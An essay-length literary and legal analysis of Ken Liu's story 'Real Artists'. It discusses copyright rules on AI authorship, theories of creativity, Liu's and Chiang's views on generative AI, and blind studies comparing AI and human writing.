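Big Semi would almost certainly not qualify as an author under American copyright law. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, listing his "Creativity Machine" as sole author and himself as owner, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and on March 18, 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal. The court read the Copyright Act as making humanity "a necessary condition for authorship," as quoted in IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

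Semaphore would do better to name its engineers as authors. Thaler argued similarly that he had created the picture by creating the machine, but the court held that he had waived this argument, as Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports. The ruling leaves open whether someone who both builds and uses an AI can be the author of its output, a gap that the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls crucial.

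The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give users of current generators enough control to make them authors. People can still claim copyright in their own work where it remains visible in the output, and in their creative selection, arrangement or modification of machine-made material.

Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office in federal court in Colorado. He used more than 600 prompts to refine an image in the generator Midjourney and compares this to using a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The Office asked him to exclude the Midjourney elements from his claim and denied registration when he refused, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. It defended the decision in a January 16, 2026 filing. Allen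 was still waiting for a ruling in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

If writing 600 instructions doesn't make Allen an author, recording the pulses of thirty viewers won't do much to make Semaphore one. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-authorship rule will have little practical effect, which seems plausible for people who use AI as one tool among several. But Semaphore has removed almost every human contribution that could support a claim of authorship. A film made entirely by Big Semi might belong to nobody from the day of its release, except for any recognizable material taken from someone else's classic. Applicants must tell the Copyright Office about any substantial AI-generated material, which would give the studio a second reason for its secrecy.

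Sophia assumes that she has probably broken the law, and she is probably right if Semaphore holds a valid copyright in *The Mesozoic*. The owner controls adaptations, and it would be hard to argue fair use for a recut of a whole film that people can watch instead of the original. She also broke the encryption, and the exemptions for noncommercial remixes cover only short excerpts. She would not own her version either, since American law gives no copyright to any part of a work that uses protected material unlawfully. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), for example, a court held that a writer had no rights in the treatment he had written without permission for a fourth *Rocky* film.

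But these rules protect only copyrighted works. If Big Semi made *The Mesozoic* unaided, Sophia infringed nothing, and her selection and ordering of shots is the kind of human contribution the Copyright Office says it will register. She could hold a copyright in her version while the studio had none in the original. Semaphore's lawyers would presumably reply that Palladon directed the film, and would then have to show what he did.

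### New, surprising and valuable

A machine might be creative without being an author. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, defined creativity in the second edition of *The Creative Mind* (2004) as the ability to come up with ideas or artifacts that are new, surprising and valuable. The definition doesn't mention intention. Boden described three ways to be creative. A person can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, explore the possibilities a style allows, or transform the style by changing one of its rules, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he stopped writing music in a home key.

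By this standard Big Semi is creative, although its target stays the same throughout. It combines cowboys with dinosaurs, and its otter swap is a small exploration. Liu writes that some of its alternatives would never occur to a human director.

In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins restated Boden's scheme with separate parts for the rules that define what counts as a possible work, the method of searching among works, and the standard for judging them. Big Semi searches under a standard that it can't change. Sophia had far less material, since she could use only existing footage, but she changed the standard by deciding that the film also had to work for girls. Big Semi couldn't have made that change however many variations it tried, though it may not be a transformation in Boden's sense, because nobody would have found a dinosaur film for girls unthinkable.

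Palladon tells Sophia that the audience determines how good a film Big Semi can make, "as you've already discovered on your own." He says that if she sits in the theater with enough other women, the algorithm will find the film she wanted, and she won't have to edit anything. He is right that a different audience can produce a different film, and that making art depends heavily on taste. Film editors choose from footage that other people shot, much as Miller chose from generated images.

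Palladon offers her a job that uses her taste but gives her no power to act on it. As an editor she could notice a flaw, work out the cause and try something else. In the theater she would be one viewer in thirty, and her face could show that a scene had missed its target but not that the target was wrong. Palladon would also make the decision to seat more women, because Big Semi cannot detect that half the public is missing from the room. Even in Palladon's account, then, a person has to change the standard.

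Even a theater full of girls might not have revealed what was wrong with *The Mesozoic*. A camera pointed at Sophia when she was seven would have recorded a child absorbed in the film, and Big Semi would have counted it a success. She discovered the problem years later by taking the film apart.

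## Ken Liu on generative AI, and the evidence from audiences

Liu discourages the kind of reading that would take "Real Artists" as his own verdict on machine-made art. In ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says he deliberately puts very little message into his fiction and counts it a success when readers attribute opposite views to him. He doesn't seem to mention the story in his interviews from 2025 and 2026. He discusses many of its questions in them, but his answers show what he thinks now, fourteen or more years after he wrote it. In a 2024 conversation, Illinois Public Media's *Sci-fi author Ken Liu on his writing, AI, and sentient toasters*, he described his younger self as a different writer, whose work he might comment on but doesn't control.

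### Clichés, private wishes and a new medium

Liu told Manifold in February 2025 that people use the word "art" for two separate practices, giving people clichés and trying to say something nobody has said before. Anyone who buys Christmas decorations wants a cliché, and so do many readers of romances written to a publisher's formula. Liu expects machines to take over much of this work and people to consume even more of it. He thinks the other kind will survive, and says he will be interested to read it if machines learn to make that too.

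He put the idea more sharply at the Singapore Writers Festival that November. According to the Daily Tribune's *Ken Liu on art, machines, and the meaning of copying*, he said that machines can take over an art if its highest ideal is to reproduce an external standard. Big Semi works to such a standard, since its target curve comes from past hits. But the story makes the distinction less clear than the interviews do. Sophia has taste and still loved Semaphore's films, and Palladon hires people like her to keep the clichés out. A machine working to an external standard might still make films that feel new to everyone who sees them.

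In the ChinaTalk interview, Liu also distinguished between AI that fulfills one person's desires and artists who follow their own vision. Someone might want a film of their favorite novel with their favorite actors. No studio will make it for them, but AI can. Liu thinks only the person who asked for it will find it interesting. He regards the two kinds of work as complementary.

Big Semi fits neither side of Liu's distinction, because it has no vision and serves the desires of thirty people at a time as a guess at what the public wants. Sophia's recut also complicates the distinction. She changed *The Mesozoic* to suit herself, as someone might now do with AI, but several million people watched the result, which suggests that a private wish can be widely shared.

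Liu's most developed idea about AI appears in "The Cinematograph and the Noematograph," an essay published by Big Think in April 2025. He begins with the Lumière brothers' screening in Paris on December 28, 1895. They showed ten films, each less than a minute long, shot with a fixed camera and no editing. Liu argues that nobody in the room could have foreseen *The Godfather*, and that cinema became interesting only when it stopped imitating the stage and developed its own language. He compares AI-made novels and movies to filmed stage plays.

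To find out what AI could do that older media can't, Liu asked ChatGPT to translate a short poem by Chen Zi'ang, a frustrated political reformer of the Tang dynasty. The first translation was literal and missed the politics. Liu then asked for more translations and the agenda behind each, and ChatGPT wrote existentialist, anti-authoritarian and Stoic versions. He found them bland as poetry, but together they made the original more interesting to him, because each seemed to have a different person behind it. He concluded that AI captures and projects points of view much as a film camera captures and projects scenes. He called AI a "noematograph," from the Greek word for a thought.

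If Liu is right, AI art will be closer to a board game than to a movie, and the people taking part will get most of the pleasure. Semaphore uses its new machine to make movies, an old product, and its audience only reacts. Liu also points out that thousands of independent filmmakers worked out the language of cinema, whereas a few powerful companies may end up controlling AI. Semaphore, with its locked doors, is an extreme case of such control.

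### The camera, and Chiang's objection

Liu compares AI with the camera in nearly every interview. He is more interested in the engravers than in the painters the camera unsettled. Engravers copied paintings onto printing plates so that more people could see them, and they had to interpret each painting much as a translator interprets a text. Photography made the copy directly, and Liu told his Singapore audience that the engravers were gone within a generation. Painters moved away from exact likeness, photographers developed a craft of their own, and the camera eventually made cinema possible. In the Illinois conversation, he drew the general rule that a copying machine splits an art into a part that machines do better and a part that people do better.

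Chiang accepts that photography became an art but doubts that AI image generators will follow. He suspects that early photography didn't look like an art because people saw few choices in it. They then discovered how many things they could do with a camera. He doesn't expect the same to happen with text prompts, because a painter makes far more decisions than a few hundred words can hold. Bennett Miller, his one example of an artist using such a tool well, has said that he couldn't get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E. Chiang thinks OpenAI has little reason to help Miller, since few customers want a product that takes months to produce an image.

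Liu agrees with much of this. He told ChinaTalk that typing a prompt involves no craft, and that artists will need controls as precise as a camera's before they make anything interesting with AI. So the two writers disagree mainly about whether anyone will build such controls. For images, Liu seems to have the better case. ControlNet, a free tool released in 2023, lets a user fix a figure's pose or the outlines of a scene before the generator fills in the rest. A mass market for easy products doesn't rule out difficult ones, either. Kodak sold its first camera in 1888 with the slogan "You press the button, we do the rest," and serious photographers continued to develop and print their own pictures.

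Chiang's objection is stronger for prose. Choosing the words is probably the finest control a person can have over a sentence, and someone who chooses all of them is writing the sentence themselves.

### How Liu works with AI

Liu has published one story written partly by a machine, *50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know* (Liu, 2026). It dates from 2020 and reappears in his new collection, *The Passing of the Dragon*. The story is an obituary for an AI that criticized the AI industry, followed by the AI's advice to other AIs. Liu explained how he wrote it in *Ken Liu*, an interview with Uncanny Magazine. The pandemic had left him unable to write for months. Two weeks before a deadline, he built a small neural network called robo_ken and trained it for about five days on all the fiction he had written.

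Robo_ken predicted one letter at a time rather than whole words, so most of its output was nonsense. But some of it sounded like slightly twisted advice, which gave Liu the idea for the list. About 10 percent of the final text came from robo_ken, mostly in the advice. Liu himself wrote the gibberish that the story attributes to its AI. His favorite line, "I never expected to sell my rational numbers," came from robo_ken unedited, and he admits he doesn't quite know what it means.

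Robo_ken recombined old work, as Big Semi does, but Liu decided what to keep. He could choose a sentence because it puzzled him, whereas Big Semi would keep it only if it moved the audience's curve in the right direction.

Liu doesn't use AI to draft his fiction and isn't interested in doing so, he told the South China Morning Post in a 2025 interview that The Star reprinted. He does use it as a "crude beta reader," meaning a test reader for unfinished work. In BetaKit's *Award-winning author Ken Liu is not afraid of AI slop* (2026), he is happy to let AI write code but calls the idea of having it write his stories "revolting." He says code is only a means to an application, while in art the idea and the execution are the same thing. He also told Annabel Lee of Singapore's Asia Creative Writing Programme that practicing the craft is the most fun part of writing.

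He wants artists who use AI to explain exactly how. In the Manifold interview he called a label such as "this work uses some AI" meaningless. He would want to know whether a machine adjusted the style of some sentences, or wrote passages that the author then rewrote. He partly does this in his account of "50 Things", where he gives the machine's share and roughly where it appears. Semaphore does not even disclose that it uses AI. It names Palladon as the director of *The Mesozoic* and makes job applicants sign confidentiality agreements.

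### People as parts of a machine

Liu told ChinaTalk that the real danger of AI is that people will treat other people as machines. He thinks this began long before AI, with the assembly line, which gave each worker one motion to repeat with as little variation as possible. Call centers did something similar by making employees follow a script. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), Liu says that forty years ago a customer service worker was a respected professional. Once companies had turned the job into a script, they could easily give the script to a language model.

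Sophia's job at Semaphore is an unusual case of this pattern. Assembly-line work doesn't depend on a worker's individuality, but Palladon wants Sophia's, including the films she has seen and how easily she cries. Her job is closer to a danger Liu describes in connection with his 2025 novel *All That We See or Seem*. He argues that when machine-made material is everywhere, human work will sell for more, and some people will respond by enslaving the humans who produce it. Sophia would be free to quit, and Semaphore would presumably pay her well, but it would still value her humanity as a raw material.

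The call center example also suggests that Semaphore might eventually replace her with a model. Every screening would add to the studio's recordings of how a sensitive viewer reacts, and once it had enough, it could try to train a model on them.

Palladon's T-shirt shows John Henry, who beat the steam hammer in a race and died from the effort. People usually honor him as a worker who proved his worth against a machine. Palladon concludes that nobody should try to compete. Liu's remarks to Manifold suggest another reading, that the problem existed before the race, in a job where a man was valued for his speed with a hammer. Liu calls it "a terrible answer" to keep machines out so that people can go on acting like machines. He would rather give people the income they need and help them find a purpose elsewhere. Palladon works as part of the machine instead of competing with it or leaving, and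 he recruits others to join him.

The problem with Liu's answer is that artists may lose their jobs before they receive the support. Many pay their rent with formulaic work such as tie-in novels, jingles and greeting cards, and they learn their trade by doing it. Without that work, some may never get as far as saying something new. Liu, who has a Harvard law degree, supported his writing for about twenty years with jobs in software and law, but few artists have that option. He told Lee that job loss and copyright are critical policy issues, yet in the same interview he warned against making policy proposals too early.

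Chiang is more pessimistic about who will benefit. In October 2026 he told the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, that it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labor and very hard to see the reverse. Liu's proposal would need governments or employers to share the gains, and he doesn't say what would make them do it.

Liu anticipates the objection that repetitive work gives people meaning as well as money. He replies that a society that leaves them no better source of meaning has failed. Some of these workers might disagree. A romance writer who enjoys working within a formula may not feel like a cog.

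### What readers choose when they don't know the author

In the noematograph essay, Liu wrote that he couldn't find a single AI-written novel that had delighted readers. Later that year, he told the South China Morning Post that YouTube has thousands of videos about writing a novel with AI but none recommending an AI-written story. This is weak evidence, because readers who enjoyed such a book might not know that AI wrote it, or might not want to admit it. Blind comparisons avoid both problems.

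Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate fifty well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of thirty authors. Then 28 expert readers, drawn from the trained writers, and 516 college-educated general readers compared unlabeled pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style.

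Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. If the AI wins a share $p$ of its comparisons, the odds ratio is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

so their figure of 0.13 for expert judgments of quality means that the prompted models won about 27 percent of the time. The other figures for prompted models in this table come from the same conversion.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI won | Fine-tuned AI won |
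|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The first column supports Palladon's hiring policy. On quality, the general readers slightly preferred the writing that the experts strongly disliked, so a machine trained to please one group would learn different habits from one trained to please the other. The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the experts scored 0.41 for the quality of the prompted excerpts, and the general readers scored 0.08.

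Fine-tuning led the experts to prefer the AI's writing, partly by removing clichés and other signs of machine writing. Liu also told ChinaTalk that models trained only on an author's published work always produce garbage, because they never learn what the author decided to leave out. The experts' preference is evidence against this, at least for passages of 450 words. But they were comparing the AI's imitations with other people's, and Han Kang might well notice faults in an imitation of her work that they missed.

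The results fit Liu's distinction between clichés and new work better. Every contestant had to reproduce an existing style, which is an external standard, and he expects machines to win at that. The study didn't test whether a model could invent a style worth imitating. It also didn't test whole novels, which the researchers thought the models of the time couldn't write without human help. They also note that AI-generated books have become popular on Amazon's Kindle store, although sales don't measure whether a book delights its readers.

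So these tests don't refute Liu's claim about novels, but mainly because they don't address it. The claim also dates from 2025, and the models in the study are now well out of date. Liu allowed that AI writing might be boring only because the models weren't very good yet.

The study gives writers of formulaic fiction more immediate cause for concern. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3 percent of what the trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The figure excludes the cost of the human work needed to turn raw output into a publishable book.

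### What a label changes

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested how authorship labels affect readers' judgments. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write versions of thirty of them. In each pair, 556 people picked the passage that better matched the intended style. Without labels, they chose the AI's version 55.3 percent of the time. The figure fell to 47.8 percent with correct labels and rose to 61.5 percent when GPT-4's text was labeled as Queneau's and his as GPT-4's.

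Some of this bias may reflect respect for a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plain labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored," and found the same bias, but only with AI models as judges. Those models also showed more bias than people in the main test. They chose AI text 29.8 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1 percent when they were swapped. A studio that used chatbots as its test audience would need to hide whether a person or an AI made the film.

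Semaphore's secrecy makes commercial sense given these numbers, since accurate labeling reduced the machine's small advantage to a rough tie. Sophia reacts much more strongly than the average reader, but the participants had no attachment to the bus story, while she had spent most of her life loving the people she imagined behind the films. Liu expects this kind of attachment to last. He told ChinaTalk that the "aura" of the human artist will still appeal to many people when AI material is everywhere.

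None of these experiments tests Liu's view that people enjoy making things with AI more than looking at what others have made. The view seems plausible for images and chatbot transcripts, but its strongest form, that other people don't find the results interesting, is wrong about music. The Velvet Sundown, a band with AI-generated songs and no human players, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025. Many of them presumably didn't know the music was AI-generated, because the band's profile described it as a synthetic project only after journalists started asking questions. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk," an AI-generated song credited to Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country song downloads, which took only about 3,000 sales because so few people still buy downloads.
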